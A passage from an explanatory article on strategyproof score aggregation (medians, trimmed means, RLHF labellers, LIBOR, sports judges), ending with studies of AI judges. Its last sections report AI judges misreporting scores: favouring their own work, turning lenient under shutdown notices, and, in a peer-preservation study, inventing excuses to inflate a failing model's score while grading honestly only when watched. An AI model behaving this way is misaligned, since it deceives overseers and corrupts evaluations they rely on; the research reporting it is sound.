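3. Take the coordinate-wise median of the labellers' weights for every combination of weights within the margins.
4. For each possible system, find the lowest reward that any of these medians gives it.
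5. Choose the system whose lowest reward is highest.

Suppose three labellers place weights of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 on detail. The mean and the median are both 0.1, so either rule leads to detailed answers. If the first labeller acts as if its weight were −5, the mean falls to −1.5 and the answers become as brief as possible, but the median is still 0.1. With the median, no labeller could gain by misreporting if the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly.

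Estimation errors bring back a small incentive to exaggerate. If each estimate has a margin of 0.15, the median weight could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.25. Because its sign is uncertain, the pessimistic rule chooses a neutral amount of detail. The second labeller, whose weight is 0.1, wants more detail. If it acts as if its weight were 0.3, the median is at least 0.15, so the system becomes as detailed as possible.

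The algorithm is therefore only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, a labeller gains no more from misreporting than

constant × κ × √((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*)

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller. The factor κ is large when a labeller's comparisons reveal little about some of the systems that the algorithm could choose. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit if κ stays the same.

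This method may lose some average reward compared with the best system. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on this loss has one term proportional to √(*d*/*k*) and another proportional to *k*√(*d*/*n*). Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The same bound holds if labellers exaggerate the size of their weights without changing any signs.

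The first term depends on the median weight approaching the mean weight as labellers are added. This happens if the weights are distributed symmetrically, but may not otherwise. If 60% of labellers have a weight of −0.1 for detail and 40% have a weight of 0.9, the mean is 0.3 but the median is −0.1. The algorithm then makes answers as brief as possible, even though detailed answers would give a higher average reward, and adding labellers does not help.

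Other methods accept different compromises. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) considers strict strategyproofness too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) keeps strict strategyproofness but requires a separate vote on every pair of answers the system will have to choose between. A participant's weights determine only which answer gets its vote, so overstating them gains nothing. But a majority with a slight preference can outvote a minority with a strong one.

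They also study *random dictatorship*, which picks one participant at random and follows its preferences. They show that a single model can give each participant the same expected benefit as this random choice. Their analysis starts from the weights that participants report and leaves out the problem of estimating weights from choices, which was the source of the remaining incentive to exaggerate in the Pessimistic Median of MLEs.

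### If the labellers are AI models

Kleine Buening and colleagues model labellers as people with stable preferences and a stake in the trained system. They also assume the labellers represent the population the system should serve, which makes the average reward a sensible goal. If the labellers are AI models, satisfying them is useful only as far as their preferences match those of the people the system should serve.

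Like AI judges, AI labellers may have no stake in the result, and so no reason to misreport. If most of them are copies of one model, that model determines the median. But AI labellers can make far more comparisons than people can, which shrinks the margins of error and therefore the incentive to exaggerate.

The assumption that a labeller has fixed weights may also be wrong. An AI judge's choice can depend on the order of the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up preferences on the spot or respond without having any. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If a labeller has no settled preference, a strategyproof method has no truthful report to encourage.

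### When reporters score different items on different scales

On a large platform, each person scores only a small fraction of the items, and some people are stricter or use more of the scale than others. An item may have only one score, in which case that person determines both the mean and the median. Even with many scores, one more can move the median from one side to the other if the panel is evenly divided.

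Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore limit each reporter's influence. Their condition, *Lipschitz resilience*, requires that removing any one reporter changes each item's score by at most a chosen amount *L*. Ten malicious reporters can then move a score by at most 10*L*, even if no honest reporter has scored the item.

The *quadratically regularised median* meets this condition. It is the value *z* that minimises

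*z*²/(2*L*) + the sum of |*z* − report| over all reports

The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part pulls the result towards a default score of 0, more strongly the further away it is. Since each report pulls with the same force, *n* reports can move the result at most *nL* from 0.

The *Lipschitz-robustified mean* first computes a quadratically regularised median with *L*/4 in place of *L*. It then moves any report more than *nL*/4 from this value to the nearest point within that distance, and averages all the reports. The table shows both rules with *L* = 0.1, for honest reporters who all submit 0.8.

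| Honest reports of 0.8 | Regularised median | With one added report of −1,000 | Robustified mean | With one added report of −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Both rules keep the wild report's effect to 0.1 or less, but they also limit the effect of honest reports until enough people have scored the item. If no report is further than Δ from 0, the robustified mean is guaranteed to equal the ordinary mean once there are 8Δ/*L* reports. With Δ = 1 and *L* = 0.1, that takes 80 reports.

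The regularised median is also the ordinary median of the *n* reports and *n* + 1 phantom reports evenly spaced from −*nL* to *nL*. A reporter with single-peaked preferences about one item therefore cannot gain by misreporting that item's score.

Capping influence does not put reporters on the same scale. Allouah and colleagues give an example in which four items have true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Some reporters score the first three items −3, −2 and 0, and others score the last three 0, 4 and 6. The reporters agree about the items but use different scales. Stretching each reporter's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first group and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second, so the groups' scores still differ on both of the items they share.

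Their algorithm, Mehestan, uses the shared items to correct this. Both groups put the second and third items 2/3 apart, so their scales already match. The second group scores both items 1/3 lower, so adding 1/3 to all of its scores gives 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3 for the four items, which have the same relative spacing as the true values. Mehestan compares every pair of reporters that have enough items in common and uses the robustified mean to combine these comparisons, which limits how much any reporter can distort the others' scales. It then uses the regularised median to combine each item's adjusted scores.

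If reporters differ only in their scales, Mehestan recovers the correct relative scores once enough of them have scored each item. The number that guarantees this is 8/*L* times the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero gaps in the true values. In the four-item example, with *L* = 0.1, this is 80 × 4² = 1,280 reports per item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a tighter cap on influence always raises the number that guarantees recovery.

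Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 reporters and 300 items. When reporters scored enough of the items, it recovered the true scores better than stretching each reporter's scores separately and then taking medians. With very few scores, the simpler method did better because too few reporters had scored the same items. Setting *L* to 0.1 reduced accuracy slightly when everyone was honest but improved it considerably when some reporters were malicious. The honest reporters in these simulations differed only in their scales, so the tests did not cover real disagreement or a bias that most reporters share.

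The caps are poorly suited to a panel of three AI judges, since with *L* = 0.1 the regularised median could never rise above 0.3. Matching scales could still help such a panel when it bars judges from scoring their own developer's model. The designer could compare two judges on the models both have scored, see whether one is stricter, and correct for this before ranking the models. But a judge might then misreport some scores to change how the designer adjusts its other scores. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether Mehestan as a whole is strategyproof.

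## How people report under mean, trimmed-mean and median rules

The theory so far predicts what reporters do if they care only about the combined score and correctly calculate their best reports. Economists have tested these predictions in the laboratory by paying participants more the closer the group's result comes to an assigned target. There is also evidence from sports juries and a panel of banks, where the stakes are higher.

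### Why dropping extreme reports leaves a motive to exaggerate

A trimmed mean ignores the most extreme reports, but a report it drops can still change which other reports it keeps. Trimming may therefore discourage exaggeration less than many people expect.

If the five reporters from earlier truthfully report their targets of 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.98, a rule that drops one report from each end and averages the rest gives 0.70. If the reporter with target 0.74 submits 1, the rule drops that report instead of 0.98, and the result rises to (0.66 + 0.70 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.78. The report has moved the result by 0.08 even though it was dropped. The 0.86 from the earlier example would serve the reporter better, because 0.78 overshoots its target.

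The reporter with target 0.62 gains nothing by reporting 0 while the others are truthful, because the trimmed mean drops the lowest report either way. It can gain once the others exaggerate. Suppose the three reporters with the highest targets submit 1 and the reporter with target 0.66 submits 0. If the remaining reporter submits its target of 0.62, the result is (0.62 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.87. If it submits 0, the result is 0.67, which is much closer to its target.

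Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, work out what happens when everyone reasons like this. Nash equilibrium is of little use because any number can be an equilibrium result, as under the median. They therefore look for a *strong equilibrium*, in which no group of reporters can all gain by changing their reports together.

Under a trimmed mean, a strong equilibrium provably always exists, and its result is unique. Unless the rule trims all the way to the median, every reporter with a target above the result submits 1 and every reporter with a target below it submits 0. Only reporters whose target equals the result may submit something in between. This is the same polarisation as under the ordinary mean.

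If *j* of *n* reporters submit 1, the rest submit 0, and the rule drops *d* reports from each end, then *n* − 2*d* reports remain, of which *j* − *d* are ones. The result is therefore

(*j* − *d*) / (*n* − 2*d*)

as long as there are at least *d* reports at each end. These values, for *j* from 1 to *n* − 1, are the phantom reports of the trimmed mean, with any value below 0 raised to 0 and any value above 1 lowered to 1. The equilibrium result is the median of the phantom reports and the targets, just as for the ordinary mean. With five reporters and one dropped at each end, the phantom reports are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The five targets above then give 2/3, compared with 0.66 under the mean and 0.70 under the median.

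Trimming gives a majority more influence over the result. If three of five reporters submit 1 and two submit 0, the mean is 0.60. Dropping the highest and lowest reports leaves two 1s and one 0, so the trimmed mean is 0.67. Louis and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, more trimming never moves the result closer to the middle of the scale or further from the median target.

With truthful reports, the trimmed mean need not fall between the median and the mean. For targets of 0, 0, 0.30, 0.36 and 1, truthful reports give 0.332 under the mean, 0.22 under the trimmed mean and 0.30 under the median. Strategic reports give 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30, respectively, which puts the trimmed mean between the other two. A designer who tests a trimmed mean on truthful reports could therefore misjudge its effect on strategic ones.

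### Who gains from trimming

Another of their examples has targets of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. The last two columns of the table show how far the strategic result is from the reporters' targets.

| Rule | Truthful result | Strategic result | Average distance from targets | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
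| Median | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

As trimming increases, the average distance falls, because the median target is the point with the smallest total distance to the targets. But the result moves further from the reporter whose target is 0.85. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the journal version of the study, shows both effects in its setting, where trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the minimum payoff.

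These payoffs measure the reporters' satisfaction, not the accuracy of the result. Louis and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a moderate result may do best by not trimming at all.

### Trimming in the laboratory

Louis and colleagues tested the theory on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100, and each member earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's number and a personal target. Forty-five students used the mean, 45 used the trimmed mean with the highest and lowest reports dropped, and 45 used the median. They played 80 rounds, except in one median session that a technical problem cut to 76, and the software formed new groups every round. Students received €5 for taking part plus €1 for every 80 points earned in ten randomly chosen rounds, for an average of €15.10.

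Each student saw all five targets, everyone's current vote and the result those votes would give, and could revise their own vote until the round ended. Each round lasted 20 seconds plus a random one to five more, so nobody could count on making the last change.

The table gives the average distance, in points, between a group's result and several benchmarks.

| Rule | Strong equilibrium | Truthful result | Median target | Middle of the scale |
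|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.63 | 8.45 | 16.95 | 15.63 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.30 | 9.41 | 13.26 | 20.28 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 31.05 |

Under the mean and the trimmed mean, the results were closer to the equilibrium than to the result of truthful voting. When Louis and colleagues modelled the result as a weighted average of the two, the equilibrium got 77% of the weight. As the theory predicts, more trimming moved results towards the median target and away from the middle of the scale.

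Trimming would not have helped a designer who wanted the average target. The result was 8.45 points from that average under the mean, 8.21 under the trimmed mean and 11.24 under the median. The difference between the mean and the trimmed mean is not significant. The experimenters chose targets for which the rules should give different results, so the gaps between rules are probably larger than they would be for randomly drawn targets.

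The votes show that trimming had a weak effect on honesty. The next table gives the average distance between a vote and the voter's target, by the target's rank in the group.

| Rule | All voters | Middle target | Second or fourth | Lowest or highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.28 | 16.98 | 22.49 | 18.68 |
| Trimmed mean | 19.53 | 14.27 | 23.57 | 16.79 |
| Median | 12.54 | 2.78 | 10.40 | 18.60 |

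Overall, people misreported about as much under the trimmed mean as under the mean, and most votes under both rules were at either end of the scale. Voters with the lowest or highest targets moderated their votes slightly under the trimmed mean. This fits the earlier example, where the reporter with the lowest target had no reason to exaggerate until others did. But this moderation was too small to offset the way trimming favours the majority.

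Under the median, voters with the middle target reported almost truthfully, while those with the lowest and highest targets misreported by as much as they did under the mean. As the theory suggests, a careless or exaggerated vote usually left them no worse off. Someone who treated all the votes as honest opinions would therefore be misled, even though the median was close to the right value.

### How often people are truthful under a median

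Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, measured how often people reported exactly their target. They recruited 120 participants at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who divided 100 units of money among three public projects in groups of five. Half of the groups used the mean for each project, and the other half used a *normalised median*, which takes the median for each project and scales the three medians proportionally so they add up to 100.

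Each participant had a target division and earned the most, 200 points, when the group's division matched it. Even a small difference reduced the payoff steeply. One hundred points were worth €1, and participants earned €13.98 on average, including €5 for attending. Each group voted on three sets of targets, first for five rounds in which members knew only their own targets and later for three rounds in which they knew everyone's.

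Under the normalised median, 18.96% of votes were truthful, about three times the 6.18% under the mean. About four votes in five under the median still differed from the voter's target.

Most untruthful votes under the median were not attempts to gain. If everyone else had been truthful, 59.72% of all votes would have been best responses. Many of these were false reports that made no difference to the result. When participants knew all the targets, those whose vote could decide the result told the truth 41.67% of the time, compared with 18.98% for the others. Some participants said in a questionnaire that, in the rounds where targets were private, they had tried to irritate the other voters. According to Puppe and Rollmann, an earlier experiment by Block (2014) with a single quantity also found that many people misreport under a median when the truth would serve them just as well.

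The scaling step can let a participant gain by lying. In one set of targets, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. A participant whose target was 20, 20 and 60 could have reported 35, 35 and 30 instead. The medians would then have been 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to the participant's target. No participant in this position discovered this strategy.

Under the mean, the best report was usually to give all the money to the project closest to one's target, and participants learned this quickly. Before they knew one another's targets, the share of truthful votes fell from 21.05% in the first round to 2.34% in the fifth, excluding one role whose equilibrium vote was truthful. Across all rounds, 35.76% of votes matched the equilibrium exactly. The figure was only 10.83% for one set of targets, where equilibrium required two participants to support a project that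 was not closest to their own target.

Puppe and Rollmann chose targets for which both rules have the same main equilibrium result, so any differences came from how people voted. The average payoff was 39.27 points per round under the normalised median and 33.33 under the mean. When participants knew all the targets, 88.89% of results under the median and 64.81% under the mean were *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other division would have made someone better off without making someone else worse off. Mistakes may explain part of this gap, since every mistaken vote moves a mean but many have no effect on a median.

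### When the rule changes the reports but not the result

A rule can produce the same results as the mean without making people exaggerate. *Beyond Outcomes* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2018) compares the mean with Median Approval, a rule in which each person votes for a range of numbers instead of one. Every number in the range receives one vote, and the result is the median of all votes cast.

Suppose three people vote for the ranges 0–40, 0–60 and 40–100. The ranges total 160 in length, and half of that is below 40, so the result is 40. If the first person, who wants a low result, narrows their range to 0–20, the result rises to 45. If they widen it to 0–46, the result rises to 41. The best vote for someone who wants a low result therefore runs from the bottom of the scale up to the result, and the best vote for someone who wants a high result runs from the result to the top. In equilibrium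 everyone's range includes the result, and that result is the same as the mean rule's equilibrium result.

The experimenters tested this on 90 students at the University of Cyprus, 45 for each rule, in groups of three that chose a number from 1 to 100. Participants received €3 for attending plus €1 for every 15 points they scored in one round from each of the experiment's two parts, which came to €13.21 on average. There were 20 rounds of voting. The results were on average 6.47 away from the equilibrium under Median Approval and 6.72 away under the mean, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

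Under Median Approval, about 80% of votes included the result, while under the mean, a typical vote was a third of the scale away from it. The experimenters then showed each group its earlier decision, asked every member to propose a replacement and picked one of the three proposals at random. Whichever rule the group had used, the best strategy was to propose one's own target. Yet members gave the earlier decision a weight of about 30% in their proposals after Median Approval and only about 10% after the mean. People seem to respect a decision more if their own vote included it.

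This confirms that polarised votes need not reflect polarised opinions, since the targets were the same under both rules. It does not show how truthful people are under an ordinary median, because Median Approval collects ranges and uses a different formula.

### Favouritism among halfpipe judges

Laboratory participants may exaggerate freely because the stakes are low and nobody expects them to be impartial, whereas professional judges have reputations to protect. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied judges in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic sport in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow. Each judge gives a run a whole-number score of up to 100. Before the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run and the result was the mean of their scores. From that season on, six or occasionally seven judges scored each run, and the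 highest and lowest scores no longer counted.

No two judges on a panel may come from the same country, so at most one judge shares a skier's nationality. Krumer and colleagues compared this compatriot judge's score with the other judges' scores for the same run, and then compared the gap before and after the change of rule. Their model is

score = run effect + judge's severity that season + α₁ × compatriot + α₂ × compatriot × trimming + random error

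where "compatriot" is 1 if judge and skier share a nationality and 0 otherwise, and "trimming" is 1 under the new rule and 0 under the old one. The run effect accounts for the quality of the performance. The favouritism under the mean is α₁, and α₂ is the change after the switch to trimming. The data cover 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs in the seasons from 2012/13 to 2023/24, except 2020/21.

| Competitions | Favouritism under the mean | Change | Favouritism with trimming |
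|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | −0.240 | 0.125 |
| Men's qualifying rounds | 0.214 | −0.078 | 0.136 |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | −0.530 | 0.105 |
| Women's qualifying rounds | 0.387 | −0.403 | −0.016 |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | −0.009 | 0.468 |

Under the mean, judges gave their compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues did, a statistically significant difference. They gave compatriots the panel's highest score about 28% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge on a panel of five would do so 20% of the time. Under the trimmed mean, the estimated favouritism fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

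However, the fall is not statistically significant in the full data. Its standard error is 0.168, so the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.57 to +0.09, which includes zero. Of the eleven overlapping samples that Krumer and colleagues examined, only the men's finals show a fall significant at the 5% level. In the women's finals, the estimate hardly changed.

At about the same time, the panels grew from five judges to six, which could shrink the measured gap even if no judge behaved differently. Krumer and colleagues calculate that this would reduce the gap by at most 20% if the compatriot's score is the highest, much less than the estimated fall. An automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores also came into use around the 2019/20 season. Snowboard halfpipe has always used trimming, so a comparison with its judges could help show whether favouritism was falling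 anyway.

If trimming did reduce favouritism, the reason may not be its effect on incentives. In the official results, one run scored under the trimmed rule received 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42, giving a trimmed mean of 56.75. If the judge who gave 53 had given 70, the rule would have dropped the 70, but the result would still have risen to 58.50. So a judge can still help a compatriot. But the official results show dropped scores crossed out, and a judge whose scores are often crossed out may look biased. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges weigh this risk to their reputation against their wish to help.

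Concern for reputation or accuracy would also explain why the favouritism was so small. A judge who cared only about raising the result would have given a score close to 100, rather than adding 0.365 points. On a panel of five, that addition raised the mean by only about 0.07 points. The laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how much a professional judge will exaggerate, because professional judges have reasons to be honest that the experiments left out.

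The field data can't separate conscious from unconscious favouritism. A judge may sincerely think a compatriot's run was better, and that bias should not change with the averaging rule. A real fall in favouritism after 2018 would therefore suggest that some of it had been deliberate.

### LIBOR, a trimmed mean with money at stake

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a key benchmark for the interest rates at which banks lend to one another. A panel of banks submitted estimates of their own borrowing costs. The published rate was the interquartile mean of these estimates, which is the average after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. The banks had an interest in the published rate because they held contracts whose value depended on it.

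In June 2012, the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million. The regulator found that the bank's LIBOR submissions had taken account of requests from its own traders, who stood to profit from a higher or lower rate. It also found that Barclays had lowered its submissions during the financial crisis to avoid looking weak. No averaging rule removes this second motive, because the bank cared about how its own submission looked.

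A single bank could raise the average even with a submission that the rule drops. Suppose 16 banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The rule drops four from each end, and the remaining eight average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.05% submits 3.20% instead, the rule drops that submission and keeps 3.13% in its place, so the average rises to 3.095%. On contracts worth $10 billion, a rise of 0.01 percentage points is worth $250,000 over three months.

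| Submissions that change | Rise in the plain mean | Rise in the interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, from 3.05% to 3.20% | 0.009 points | 0.010 points |
| One bank, from 3.05% to 4.00% | 0.059 points | 0.010 points |
| Four banks, from 3.05–3.08% to 3.20% | 0.034 points | 0.040 points |

With trimming, the wild submission of 4.00% does no more damage than the plausible 3.20%. But trimming doesn't protect against the plausible submission, which moves the trimmed mean slightly more than the plain mean. Banks that coordinate can move the trimmed mean further. A submission of 3.20% also attracts less suspicion, so a bank that wants to avoid being caught would probably choose it under either rule.

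The regulator's findings show that a bank with a stake in the result of a trimmed mean skewed its submissions. They do not measure how much trimming helped, because LIBOR offers no comparison with an untrimmed rule. Krumer and colleagues cite a study by Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2017), which calculated that a plain mean would have been easier to manipulate. But that calculation used submissions from banks that knew the rule was a trimmed mean, and they might have reported differently under another rule. The International Organization of Securities Commissions recommended trimmed means in 2013, saying that they weaken an individual's incentive to manipulate. Trimming does weaken the incentive to submit extreme figures, but a bank could still gain from a modest distortion.

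### How far this applies to AI models

The arithmetic in these studies applies to any reporter, but how often a reporter exaggerates depends on its incentives. The experiments paid people for moving the result, an incentive most AI judges don't have. How often people exaggerated is therefore a better guide to models that are rewarded in training for the panel's result, or told to support one side, than to other AI judges.

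AI judges may also learn differently from people. The Karlsruhe participants needed only a few rounds of feedback to abandon truthful voting under the mean. An AI judge that scores each answer in a fresh session sees no earlier results, so it cannot learn this way. Training could still teach it to exaggerate, though more slowly, if its reward depends on the combined score and exaggerating increases that reward.

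People also failed to find the lie that would have benefited them under the normalised median. An AI model that can write and run a program could find it by trying many reports, so a rule that is safe with people because they find it confusing may not be safe with AI models. The freeski judges may have exaggerated so little because their careers depended on looking impartial. AI judges have no such careers, although a developer can replace a judge whose scores are often extreme.

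## Whether AI models distort their assessments on purpose

The theory of exaggeration applies to an AI model only if the model's scores depend on their consequences. A model with a fixed bias toward confident answers gives them the same inflated scores whether the scores decide a prize or nobody reads them. A model distorts its scores on purpose, in the limited sense used here, if it acts as if it chose each score for its effect. To test for this, an experimenter has to change the consequences, keep the work the same and see whether the scores change.

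A change in a judge's score is not necessarily an exaggeration. A judge that decides the result alone does best by reporting its target, so an inflated score shows only that its target differs from its assessment. The median does not correct that kind of distortion.

### Favour without a plan

Many studies have found that AI judges rate their own answers too highly. A judge could do this because it recognises its own work, because it prefers the style it writes in, or because its answers really are better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison by giving the judges no generated text to read. Ten models each made 30 selections, each of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and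 coherence.

When the judges did not know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. But some models chose better than others, and most judges agreed on which. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. An analysis that let the effect vary between judges also found no significant average advantage, but the differences between judges were large, so a particular judge may still favour its own work.

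In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge that a selection was its own or another language model's, regardless of its true source. They used pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally when no labels were shown. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and the true source made no significant difference.

| Judge | Own minus others' selections, no labels | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
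|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

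All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, including the two that had rated their own selections well below the rest. About two thirds of the average effect came from marking down work labelled as another model's.

This bias need not be deliberate, since the judges had nothing to gain from a high score. In a repeat of the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A judge trying to help its own proposal would have had no reason to lower any of its scores, which makes a deliberate strategy even less likely. A panel's designer can usually avoid the bias by leaving the labels out.

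Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, studied a panel whose members did have something to gain, at least nominally. Twelve models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and scored every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers ranked each model by the scores it received from the other eleven, using 55,440 scores in all. Most models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers gave those answers, although for several the gap was close to zero or negative. Some of the gap may come from leniency toward all answers, because a judge that gives everyone half a point more than its colleagues do will also give itself half a point more.

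This ranking leaves out self-scores, which stops a model from raising its own average but not from lowering its rivals'. If one of the twelve models scores every rival's answers a point lower, each rival's average falls by 1/11 of a point, or about 0.09, and the harsh model's own average stays the same. The models with the highest peer scores tended to be the harshest judges (a correlation of −0.69), which is consistent with sabotage. However, any harsh judge gains this advantage, whatever the reason for its harshness, and better models may also notice more mistakes. When Margalit and colleagues corrected for severity in two ways, the top five stayed in the same order and no model moved more than two places. They describe their models as prompted evaluators rather than strategic ones, and did not test whether any marked rivals down to gain rank.

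### Judges told what their verdicts will do

A more direct test is to change the stated consequences of the assessment. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, collected 1,520 answers and had three models label each one safe or unsafe under four prompts. The neutral prompt described the judge as a helpful assistant and mentioned no consequences. The other three each added a consequence for the models being assessed. In one, models with consistently low scores would be retrained; in another, they would be permanently taken out of service; in the third, models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

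The added notices mattered most for subtly harmful answers, such as one that explains which household chemicals react dangerously but leaves out the safety advice. The table gives the percentage of these answers that each judge labelled unsafe for two sets of test prompts, HarmBench and WildGuard.

| Judge and test set | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
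| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

On HarmBench, every judge became more lenient under every notice, but the WildGuard results are much less clear. Across all four types of answer, from good to blatantly harmful, the share of unsafe labels fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points for the two sets together, which is more than their detailed results support. On a third set, of ordinary questions, the judges mostly became more lenient towards flawed answers but stricter towards refusals.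 DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% of these refusals unsafe under the neutral prompt and 66% under the threat of shutdown.

The researchers expected the prospect of wide release to make judges stricter, since a mistake could then harm more people. They call the opposite result a paradox and suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict when the stakes seem high. But the result would be unsurprising if the judges favoured the model they were assessing, because a "safe" label helps that model in all three cases.

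The results show that the added text changed some verdicts, but not that the consequences it mentioned were the reason. The experiment didn't include an equally grave notice that mentioned no consequences, or one saying that a low score would help the assessed model. If judges became stricter after reading the second kind of notice, that would be good evidence that they were choosing verdicts for their effect.

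DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for signs that the notices had influenced the model. They looked for terms such as "retrain", "shut down" and "my score", and report no match in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that nobody could detect the bias by reading the judge's reasoning.

That conclusion rests on one judge and a list of keywords, and there are reasons to doubt the count. The detailed results cover only about 3,460 of the judgments. The list also included the ordinary words "consequence" and "production", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful material, so a count of exactly zero could mean that the search went wrong.

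### Scores that could shut down another model

For *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song gave eight models tasks in a fictional scenario, set at a company where doing the job faithfully would lead to another AI model being shut down. In some tasks, the job was to score that model's work. The scoring model could learn from its instructions that a low score meant shutdown, and it could learn how well the two models had worked together from company files or its own stored notes. Nobody asked it to protect the other model.

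Some AI judges raised the scores of failing models enough to keep them in service. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes working notes in which Gemini 3 Pro found technical excuses for marking wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would lift the other model above the threshold for staying in service. Some judges also graded accurately when led to think people were monitoring them, but inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. A fixed bias would not explain the reference to the threshold or the effect of monitoring. Of the evidence on AI judges discussed here, this comes closest to showing that a judge chose a score for its effect.

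The obvious objection is that the scenarios are artificial. The company is fictional, and the researchers designed the work so that an honest score would condemn the other model. Judges in real grading jobs rarely get a record of their past dealings with the model they are grading. Similar results have also depended on the set-up before. According to Kahn, researchers at Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without that language.

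Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language and never mentioned protecting another model. This answers the objection about wording, but a record of friendly cooperation next to a shutdown threshold may still prompt the model to act out a story. The team lists role-playing as one possible explanation. It also ran trials with software that companies use to build AI agents, but these tested whether a model would copy another model's files, not how it would score the other model's work.

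An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), tested five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, with more protection for models that had been good colleagues. The size of the effect varied more. For Gemini 3 Flash, some rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it reran that model with the same settings.

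The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job if the score was low. The four models tested this way did not protect the human significantly more or less than they protected the AI. This counts against the idea that AI models protect other AIs out of loyalty. A reluctance to cause harm by giving a low score would fit the result better, and could also affect AI models that mark exams or assess staff. But the researchers did not establish the cause, and they measured other protective behaviour as well as scoring.

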